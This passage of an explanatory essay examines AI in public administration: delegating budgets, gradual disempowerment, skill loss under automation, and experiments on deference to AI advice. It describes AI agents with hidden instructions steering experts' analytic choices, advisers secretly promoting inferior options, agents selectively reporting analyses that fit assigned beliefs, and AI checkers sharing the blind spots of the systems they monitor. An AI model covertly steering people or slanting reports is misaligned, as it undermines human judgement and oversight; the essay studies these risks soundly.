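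A finance minister can usually meet these conditions. The minister explains the budget to parliament. The opposition and the press criticize it in detail, and voters can remove the government. The forecasting AI can meet them too, if independent economists can test its figures and parliament can get forecasts from another source.

When an AI picks the budget, replacement is the hardest condition to meet. Parliament could publish the AI's values, hear objections and repeal the law that gave it power. But voters who remove a finance minister often want different priorities, and they would not get them from a more accurate AI that still valued lifting a child out of poverty at €30,000. Parliament would have to reconsider the AI's values. To take back control of the budget, it would need members and treasury officials who could still write one. The comparison with earlier delegation therefore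 supports letting an AI make the forecast much more strongly than it supports letting an AI choose the budget.

Human delegates also sometimes refuse to do as they are told. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree and resist, and that the US Constitution assumes this friction. If a minister wanted the child poverty figures left out of a report, a treasury official might object, resign or call a newspaper, while software might just omit them. Officials can also obstruct a government that voters have just elected. But a government that replaces its officials with AI loses the check they provide without anyone having voted to abolish it.

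### Whether AI spreads power or concentrates it

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, for good or ill, so much depends on who controls it. A US government health program, for instance, rewards companies for using AI to quickly reject requests for treatment deemed wasteful, but an agency could equally use AI to approve necessary treatment faster. Their main principle is that democracies should use AI to strengthen many separate decision-makers rather than to automate a central authority's decisions.

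They are therefore open to judges choosing their own AI tools, but worry about one large company's product spreading throughout the courts. They make a similar distinction for legislatures. A member who uses a trustworthy AI to turn her principles into a bill needs less help from lobbyists, but members give away their own power if their offices mainly use AI to write up what party leaders or powerful interest groups want.

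On this view, it matters a great deal who can use the forecasting AI. If only the finance ministry has it, the opposition must argue against figures that it cannot reproduce. If every party, union and newspaper can run it, they can test the government's budget and propose others. Even the AI that picks budgets becomes less troubling if each party has a copy set to its own values. Parliament would then receive several budgets, could see the values behind each, and would still have to vote, so the AI would be an adviser.

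*AI Has a Democracy Problem* criticizes Schneier and Sanders for leaving the prevention of tyranny off their list of democracy's purposes. Their principle of spreading power partly answers this criticism, but giving more people access to AI does not guarantee them independent advice. Suppose every party rents its model from the same company, and the model estimates that Budget A would keep 100,000 children out of poverty when the true figure is 60,000. Members who would pay €40,000 per child will all choose the wrong budget by their own standards, and no party will have a different figure that could reveal the error.

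## Arguments that reliance on AI grows until it cannot be undone

A parliament that puts an AI in charge of some decisions can pass another law to take them back. Several writers argue that this would become harder every year, even though nobody had chosen to give the power up. The argument has five steps:

1. AI saves officials effort.
2. Its mistakes become rare, so checking its work looks wasteful.
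3. The office employs fewer people, and those who stay lose the skills they no longer use.
4. Work speeds up until people cannot follow it.
5. Withdrawing the AI would now cost more than the office can bear.

Governments have already taken the first step, as Britain did with Consult. There is much less evidence for the other steps, and the last two are mostly forecasts.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

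The worry about skills is older than modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about chemical plants and aircraft, where a computer handles normal running and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Operators usually take over when the process is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had little practice after months of watching a computer. Physical skills fade without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results.

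Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills. Nevada's unemployment office may face the same problem. Its present referees learned the job by writing every ruling themselves, but a referee hired in 2030 may only ever correct AI drafts.

Watching the computer is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge says that judging whether those decisions are right is "an impossible task" for the operator.

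Some of these problems are milder in a government office. A plant operator may have only minutes to act, while a referee can put a strange draft aside and read the file again tomorrow. The referee can also look up a law that the draft cites without being a better lawyer than the AI overall. The argument about practice applies more readily, because deciding appeals is also a skill that people learn by doing. But Bainbridge did not study offices, and researchers have only begun to measure how much skill people lose when AI does this kind of work.

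The paper concludes that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. This is awkward for anyone who sets a budget, because training looks least necessary for these systems.

### When checking stops paying

An invented office shows how sensible savings could lead to trouble. It decides 100,000 cases a year with AI, and a share *e* of the AI's decisions are wrong. A check costs *c* and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. Each error that gets through costs *L*. On average a check saves *e* × *d* × *L*, so checking pays when

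*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check costs £10, an error costs £1,000, and an office's skilled staff catch 80% of errors. The office checks every case when checking saves money on average, and none when it doesn't.

| Situation | Average saving per check | Does the office check? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 5% of cases, skilled staff | £40 | Yes | 1,000 |
| AI wrong in 1% of cases, skilled staff | £8 | No | 1,000 |
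| AI wrong in 5% of cases, staff who catch only 15% of errors | £7.50 | No | 5,000 |

If the office stops checking the AI's decisions when its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the public gets as many wrong decisions as before and the office saves £1 million a year. Stopping the checks is therefore reasonable on these figures. But if the staff lose their skill at checking and the AI then gets worse again, perhaps because the law has changed, a check will save less than it costs. The office will then carry on without checks and let through 5,000 errors.

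Those errors cost £5 million. With skilled staff, the office would have spent £1 million on checks and lost another £1 million to the errors they missed, so the lost skill costs £3 million in such a year. If the AI had one bad year in ten, keeping people in practice would be worth up to £300,000 a year, but an office that looks only at this year's figures would see no reason to spend the money.

The rule also ignores the fact that checks reveal when *e* has changed. An office that has stopped checking may still believe that the AI is wrong in 1% of cases long after the figure has risen to 5%. It would then not resume checking even if its staff were as skilled as ever. Skilled staff could check 1,000 random cases for £10,000 and would find about 40 errors instead of the usual 8, which is hard to miss. But staff who catch only 15% of errors would find seven or eight instead of one or two, which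 is much easier to attribute to chance.

The rule also assumes that the office bears the whole cost of its errors. If a wrong refusal costs a claimant £1,000 but the office only £200, each check saves the office just £8 on average, even when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the staff are skilled, so the office would never have checked. Appeals, compensation and bad publicity make officials bear more of the cost. Letting people contest decisions therefore protects them and gives the office a reason to keep checking.

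Poland's job centres only partly illustrate the second step. They show that busy staff may skimp on checking, but not that staff do so because a system has become accurate.

### How offices could run short of skilled people

An office can lose skilled staff without dismissing anyone. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that employers may use AI to close the entry routes into skilled work, while good results hide how much the work still depends on human review and training. The experienced staff in such an office keep the work up to standard, so nobody notices until they retire that there is no one to replace them.

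The shortage could begin before AI can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to be deciding benefit appeals in ten years has less reason to train as a referee, and the department has less reason to pay for the training. If the AI then turns out worse than expected, the department may have too few referees to do without it.

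This is a plausible account of how the third step could happen, but it isn't evidence that it has. The US General Services Administration lost thousands of staff while it was automating work, but that doesn't show that AI caused people to leave or that those who stayed became less skilled.

### From one office to the whole state

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that governments serve their citizens for two reasons. Citizens control governments deliberately, above all by voting, and governments depend on citizens' work, which limits how badly they can treat them. AI could remove that dependence while leaving elections in place.

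One argument is that a state needs its people in three ways. It needs their taxes, which gives it a reason to educate them and help them prosper. It needs them as soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. It also needs them to write, interpret and apply the law, which leaves room for human judgement. A state that could tax AI companies, patrol with machines and run its offices with software would lose less by ignoring its citizens. People might still vote, but the politicians they elected would ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

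Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would give the state more power over its citizens because they would depend on it for their income. In *Also very rough response*, an online discussion that includes replies from some of the paper's authors, a participant compares a worker, who can still earn a living if she loses her savings, with a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension. People living on state payments would be in the pensioner's position, with only their votes to protect them.

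*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply to the paper, accepts that states might lose interest in ordinary citizens but disputes that everyone would lose power. It argues that if AI systems do what they are told, the people who run governments and AI companies will still be in charge, and truthful AI advisers can warn them when they are about to lose control. On this view, a few people would probably hold a great deal of power. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a democracy's citizens would be shut out of power in either case.

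The paper argues that even the leaders would probably not be safe, because an institution's AI would probably serve the institution rather than its nominal head. Its example is Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the name of a king who has no real say in how it is spent. Another participant objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. The history of the British monarchy shows that formal authority can become empty, but it also suggests that people losing power tend to notice and fight back.

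### What oil states suggest

No government yet depends on taxes from AI, so Kulveit and colleagues use oil states as a comparison. A *rentier state* gets much of its income from a source such as oil and relatively little from taxing its people's work. Its government therefore needs their cooperation less, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, and list Norway as a rentier state alongside Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Norway is also a secure democracy, so oil money alone is not enough to make a state ignore its citizens.

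The research on oil supports the comparison only in part. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combines earlier studies and finds that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, though the link varies considerably between regions and kinds of institution. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that countries ended up 8% less democratic on average than they would have been without their biggest oil discoveries. But India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic when their discoveries peaked, did not change significantly. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) finds no robust long-run effect.

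The institutions countries had before oil wealth may explain much of the disagreement. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus* finds signs of harm when it does not account for countries' existing democratic institutions. In *Oil countries* (2025), Paldam and Saadaoui conclude from 18 members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, that oil wealth strengthened the authoritarian rule already in place. Oil seems more likely to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies, which is mildly reassuring for countries that are democratic before AI money arrives.

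Oil's effect on democracy may also be reversible. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* follows 36 countries and finds that their democracy scores were about nine percentage points above the trend 15 years after oil production peaked. However, income from AI might not run out the way oil does.

A bigger difference between oil and AI is that a government funded by oil still needs people to staff its police stations and tax offices, and those people can refuse to cooperate. AI might replace them as well as the taxpayers. The danger could therefore be greater than the history of oil states suggests, although that history is not evidence of how likely AI is to replace the people who work for the state.

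### Competition and speed

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, gives the fullest account of the last two steps. They expect AI to begin with emails and paperwork, then run projects and whole departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for any person to handle. They predict a "self-reinforcing dependence" in which AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up, and anyone who insists on human decisions falls behind. Eventually, switching off the AI would be like switching off the power grid, and people would no longer have the skills to take over. This sequence is a forecast, and they offer no data to support it.

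The forecast depends on competition, which affects some parts of government far more than others. An air force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Tax inspectors may need AI to keep up with companies that use it to hide profits. But Nevada's appeals office has no rival, since claimants cannot take their appeals to Utah. A referee can spend an afternoon on a ruling without Nevada losing out to another state. Claimants are still waiting for their money, so the office has good reason to work faster, but not so fast that a person can't follow the work.

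Such offices do face pressure from above. Legislators compare the cost of a case from one year to the next, and the United Arab Emirates plans to judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI. But a government creates this pressure and can remove it. Pressure from the public might be harder to control. If AI made appeals so easy to write that three times as many people appealed, Nevada would have to hire many more referees, make people wait or let AI do more of the work.

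As a remedy, Bainbridge's paper proposes that if people have to supervise a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. A benefits office could adopt this rule with a modest loss of efficiency, but a missile defence system could not, so the argument from competition is hardest to answer for a democracy's armed forces.

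### Whether governments could turn back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that even serious rivals could probably stop increasing their reliance on AI. Governments can regulate companies, only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each has reason to keep an agreement. A government can limit AI in its own benefits office without such an agreement, by issuing a rule.

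Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because people will try harder to get round a rule the more burdensome it is, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. Competition between countries mainly affects armies and economies, but the temptation to get round rules also exists in benefits offices, where a manager with a backlog has a strong incentive to let human review become a formality. A rule is even weaker when the office approves its own standard, as New Zealand's welfare ministry does.

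Governments have withdrawn some systems, including Poland's scoring of unemployed people and New Zealand's automation of some grants. Both cases suggest that not every use of AI becomes irreversible. But the systems were simple and people could still do the work without them, so these cases are weak evidence of whether an office could stop using AI after relying on it for twenty years.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or influence are likely to organise, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries with different laws and histories are also unlikely to change in the same way at the same speed. This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people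 do not respond. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička grants that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

Jedlička also takes seriously the possibility of *lock-in*, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse because everyone has built around it. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard, whether or not it was the best. An AI system could likewise become hard to remove, even if it made poor decisions, because other offices had adapted their forms and databases to it.

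*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on AI from losing power for good, which happens only when people permanently lose any realistic means of changing the arrangements. An office that needed three years and a great deal of money to manage without AI would be badly dependent on it, but a determined government could still end that dependence.

Nobody knows how likely it is that reliance on AI will become irreversible. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards, but these figures come from a simulation, not from observing any institution. In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours recommends that more people work on the problem but says it is very uncertain about the probability.

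One hopeful reply is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them deal with it. This argument holds only if somebody can see the problem developing. 80,000 Hours points out that early adopters of AI may see only success, and that officials may discover only later that they don't understand a system well enough to change it. In the invented office, the rise in errors from 1% to 5% could also be called gradual, but nobody was looking for it.

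AI could do some of the checking, as it did with Estonia's gambling tax. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many problems of oversight would shrink if everyone had an AI to represent their political interests. Suppose the invented office had an AI checker that cost £1 a case and caught half of all errors. Even when only 1% of decisions are wrong, each check would save £5 on average, so it would once again be worth checking every case, and this would stop 500 of the 1,000 errors.

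But if the checker is built on the same model as the system it checks, it may overlook the same mistakes. If it catches only 5% of them, each £1 check saves only 50p and gives the office false confidence. Bainbridge raised this problem about alarms in 1983, asking who would notice when the alarm system wasn't working. To find out whether its checker is missing mistakes, the office needs somebody who can still decide a case without it.

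## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice

The fear that officials will stop questioning AI is partly a claim about behavior, which researchers can test by varying the advice, keeping the rest of the task the same, and counting how many people follow it. Older experiments mostly gave the advice as scores, which participants often ignored. In newer experiments, where a language model gives reasons for its advice or does much of the task, participants have followed the advice far more often.

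### A score against a written evaluation

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports an experiment that asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

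The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. If people defer to machines, more of them should dismiss that teacher when they think the score came from an algorithm.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
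| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | about 5% | about 8% |

Few people followed the score, regardless of its source. In the first two experiments, about four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The civil servants trusted the algorithm significantly less than they trusted the consultants.

These results are good evidence that people do not automatically obey a computer, but the conditions made it easy to disobey. Participants saw the written evaluation next to the score, had only three teachers to consider, and had no backlog. Poland's job centre clerks, who almost never overruled their scoring system, were short of time and feared trouble with their supervisors.

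The participants may have judged badly. They had read that the score was 95% accurate, yet nearly nine in ten overrode it. If the score was that accurate, many of them probably dismissed the wrong teacher by rejecting correct advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. The experiments cannot settle this because the teachers were imaginary, so there was no later teaching performance to check the decisions against.

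Other early experiments also found that algorithms' advice could have little effect on people's judgments. In 2019, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi showed members of the public the details of arrests and asked them to predict who would reoffend. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that an algorithm's prediction did not significantly change participants' answers, even when they received feedback on its high accuracy or earned money for correct answers.

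### Advice that fits a stereotype

People who ignore most advice may still accept the advice that suits them. In a similar experiment on reoffending, also from 2019, Green and Chen found that participants followed the algorithm more closely when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. Both tendencies disadvantage black defendants, even if the algorithm itself treats everyone alike.

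In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for the same selective adherence by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. About half the participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and the rest saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher 12.3% of the time when she was called El Amrani and 8.6% of the time when she had the Dutch surname.

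That gap amounts to about 14 extra dismissals among 383 people, and its statistical significance is borderline. If names made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one this large in either direction about 8% of the time. The gap also came mostly from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Their dismissal rate rose from 6.2% to 12.9% with the Moroccan name, while the rate among those who thought an algorithm had produced it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. This difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Still, the experiment is better evidence that people use advice in general selectively than that they do so with algorithms in particular.

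The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of them named the scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. Consistent with this, civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms trusted the algorithm about as much as they trusted the consultants. But civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and there is no survey of the same people from before the scandal to compare with.

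A more recent experiment on hiring found no selective adherence, as participants followed the AI about as often when its advice went against the stereotype as when it matched. Without AI, they split almost evenly between white and non-white candidates. Brookings reports that when an AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates for those jobs, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time.

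The even split without AI suggests that participants found the candidates about equally good, whereas the Dutch participants had a written reason to reject the score. People may follow AI most readily when they have no strong reason of their own to do otherwise. Many government decisions are like this, because the cases that need much thought tend to be hard ones, with arguments on both sides.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

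In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, an experiment on hard choices made by experts who work with AI agents. The paper begins with the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out from data whether one thing causes another. Each analyst studied a fictional farming cooperative that paid for an advice service, and had to recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%. The analysts worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs.

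The analysts had to make four choices that had no single right answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of the options. The analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms' results directly, with adjustments, or compare how much the results had changed over time. They also had to decide which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data.

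For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% against 14%). The agent had the most influence over how to measure productivity, where 92% chose the option it favoured, and the least over which farms to cover, where 81% did, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

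Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for one. Mediafax reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The comparison is strong because a coin flip determined whether the agent would agree, so agreement did not depend on the analyst's skill or confidence.

The same figures suggest that having a view gave some protection. With a fair coin, the agent would disagree with these analysts about half the time, so they would end up on its side in about 77% of cases (the average of 60% and 94%). The overall figure was 86%, so analysts who had not stated a view must have sided with the agent more than 86% of the time. But people who speak up early may be harder to persuade, so making everyone state a view first might not have the same effect. Even among those who did so unprompted, most gave way when the agent disagreed.

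The analysts certainly relied on the agent, but this was not automation bias, because both options were reasonable and the analysts had no evidence that the agent was wrong. It was deference if they went along with the agent's arguments without weighing them, but Herdağdelen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this happened. Being open to a good argument is a virtue in an analyst, but the agent gave some analysts a good argument for one option and the rest a good argument for the other, and it usually persuaded analysts in both groups. Analysts who had heard both arguments might have decided differently.

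### How the choices shaped the recommendation

The agent also favoured one side of the final question, whether to extend the service, but had less influence here. When it favoured extension, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it did not. In the main analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, the effect was 17 percentage points. The p-value was 0.069, so an effect at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the agent's preference made no difference. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the test counted only effects in the expected direction, which makes it lenient.

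The agent could still affect the analysts' answer to the final and most important question, because it had already influenced the four choices behind the estimate they compared with the board's threshold. Suppose that the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%. An analyst whom the agent persuades to use the first measure will recommend extending the service, and one persuaded to use the second will recommend ending it. Both would be following their figures, and the agent would not need to persuade them any further.

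The results fit this explanation. Using only the four coin flips, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. They did not plan this test in advance and it rests on at most 50 recommendations, so the 82% deserves less weight than the 86%. But it is the most important result for a government, because a minister who asks whether the recommendation follows from the evidence will find that it does, and may never learn that another reasonable measure would have reversed it.

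Careful reviewers may also fail to notice when an AI's analysis is slanted. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs and had them analyse the same data on questions in politics, public health, psychology and biology. The agents tried various analyses, tended to report those that fitted their beliefs, and reached different, often opposite conclusions. Many of the reports still passed a review of their methods. A review that establishes that an analysis is sound still cannot establish why the agent chose it over equally sound alternatives.

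### What the analysts thought had happened

After the task, most analysts correctly remembered what they had chosen. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Leaving out the agent need not be dishonest, because someone who asks why an analyst used yield per hectare wants to know the reason, not who thought of it first.

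More worryingly, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. So a department that wanted to know how much its staff defer to AI would have to vary the advice without telling them, much as the researchers did, because it could not find out by asking them.

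According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With only 50 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience, but other research also gives reason to doubt that expertise is enough. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it, though six people are too few to prove much about experts in general.

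### How far the Anthropic result extends

The experiment covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An ordinary agent might mention both options or favour one only slightly, and people would then probably follow it less often. The 86% is therefore evidence of how much an agent can influence experts, but a poor estimate of how much it usually does.

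A smaller weakness is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration matters little for the 72-point gap, which would appear under almost any reasonable analysis, but it matters more for the borderline result on the final recommendation.

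Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared only agents that favoured one option with agents that favoured the other, and did not test the same advice from humans. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought that comparison essential. They gave some people the same advice from human consultants, and found that the algorithm had no special authority. In the study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, a persuasive human assistant who had done all the coding might have swayed the analysts just as much. The finding would then be less about AI, but almost as important to a government, because no human assistant works for thousands of officials at once.

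### When following the advice is a mistake

Both options were reasonable, so the analysts could not make a serious mistake. Two other studies from 2026 gave people advice that was worse than the alternatives or false.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate their options in everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Some advisers were neutral, and others had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the misleading advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% of people called one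 of the misleading advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one.

This suggests that an office that relies on user satisfaction to find faults in its AI may miss them. However, the participants were choosing for themselves and had no training in the subject. A benefits officer who knows the rules might spot bad advice about benefits more easily than bad advice about weight-loss drugs.

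Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi ran five experiments with 3,132 people in which all the AI's advice was wrong. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. According to TecnoAndroid, people who saw the AI's suggestions said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

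An experiment in which the advice is always wrong is unrealistic and cannot measure whether people can tell good advice from bad. The fall in "I don't know" answers matters more, because an official who admits to not knowing will open the file or ask a colleague, and a plausible answer on the screen gives them less reason to do either. If AI also makes people in offices less likely to say they don't know, it could suppress the doubt that leads them to check its advice.

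### Why an agent may sway people more than a score

An officer who doubts a fraud score can check it against the rest of the case and reject it if the claimant's payslips are in order. But if an AI agent has already chosen the payslips and worked out the income, the officer may have to redo that work to find evidence that the agent is wrong.

Officials can also copy the agent's reasons straight into the decision letter, much as the analysts repeated the agent's points. Officials who have only a score may notice when they write the letter that they have no justification of their own. Written reasons can help officials find a mistake, but only if they check those reasons.

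A language model can tailor its reasons to the person it is advising. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them AI advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. The researchers wrote the advice so that the same value could support either choice. Someone who put family first might read advice to refuse the promotion to be with their children, or to accept it because the money would help care for them. When participants picked an adviser, their most common choice (40%) was the one that used their own values to justify the option those values would normally oppose.

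That is partly encouraging, since it suggests many people want an adviser who challenges them. It also means that people can't judge whether an AI's advice is sound by whether they agree with its values. An AI could give an official who cares most about fairness an argument based on fairness for granting an appeal, or an equally fluent one for refusing it.

People become warier of AI as it gets more power. In the same study, the share who would use none of the advisers rose from 12% when the AI would only be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf. But these were hypothetical choices about private life, and officials often cannot refuse the system their employer has bought.

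Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in sessions with Claude Code and attribute each one to the person or the AI. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This offers some reassurance that people are in charge in ordinary use, but the classifier could credit an analyst with choosing a measure that the agent had argued for. The 70% is therefore probably an upper limit on how much of the planning people do independently.

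There are good reasons, then, to expect agents to have more influence than scores, but the experiments do not prove it. The gap between 11% for the Dutch school boards and 86% for the analysts exaggerates the difference, because the school boards had evidence against the score, while the analysts had none against the agent. In the hiring experiment, people followed AI about 90% of the time even when it only recommended candidates. None of these experiments ran a fairer test, which would give officials the same recommendations on the same cases in three forms: as a bare score, as a score with written reasons, and from an agent that had also prepared the file.

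### Whether the person improves the result

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise. Working together tended to improve on the person's results when the person was the better judge, but to fall short of the AI's results when the AI was better.

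A conscientious official can make an AI's decisions less accurate overall by reviewing them. In a hypothetical office, an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, while the official alone would get 800 right. Working with the AI, the official corrects 30 of its 100 errors but also overturns 50 of its 900 correct decisions. Together they get 880 right, more than the official alone but fewer than the AI alone.

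On these figures, the office would get more decisions right without the official. But if the law changed and the AI got only 700 right, an official who still corrected 30% of its errors and spoiled about the same share of its correct decisions as before would raise the total to about 751. The official would then add about 50 correct decisions, after reducing the total by 20 last year. The official working alone would do better still, with 800, if the new law were no harder to apply by hand. An average taken while the AI is doing well is therefore a poor guide to how much the official would help when the AI is doing badly.

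The meta-analysis covers older AI systems, and the best models of 2026 are better than people at many more tasks. If its pattern still holds, people who overrule these models will make the result worse more often. In the Anthropic experiment, 3 of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without AI. Those with the agent finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. However, the 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so some of the difference may be due to the people. If even half of it is due to the agent, an office that banned agents to protect its staff's independence would make more mistakes.

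### Many officials, one model, several years

Coin flips in the Anthropic experiment decided which of two options each agent favoured. As a side effect, the agents' influence roughly cancelled out across the group. This would not happen in a real government, since officials who all use the same model would probably get similar advice.

Suppose that experts without AI are evenly divided between two options, so that two of them working separately agree half the time. If both then use an agent that favours the first option, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will both choose the first option in about 74% of cases and the second in about 2%. They will therefore agree about 76% of the time. A minister who asks for a second opinion will usually get the same answer, and may take it as confirmation. The researchers in the experiment knew which option each agent favoured, but the minister and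 the two experts would not.

An hour-long experiment also cannot show how people's use of AI advice changes over time. Officials who use a system every day might learn that it favours certain arguments and start to allow for them. Or they might see it get many routine cases right and stop reading new ones closely. Feedback would affect which happens, but many offices get little of it, because someone who is wrongly refused a benefit may never appeal. The analysts in the Anthropic experiment received no results from their earlier decisions, and the farms were fictional, so they had no chance to learn how reliable the system was or which arguments it favoured.

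Real consequences could also make people either more or less likely to follow AI advice. An official who can ruin a family by getting a case wrong has more reason to be careful than a participant dismissing an imaginary teacher. But she may also have 40 more cases to finish by Friday and a supervisor who questions her only when she overrules the AI.

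## Field studies of judges and caseworkers who receive AI advice

Judges who set bail do face real consequences, and courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, partly because judges often overrule them. But the Polish job centre clerks and Spanish police described earlier almost always followed the scores they were given.

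### Why the results are hard to read

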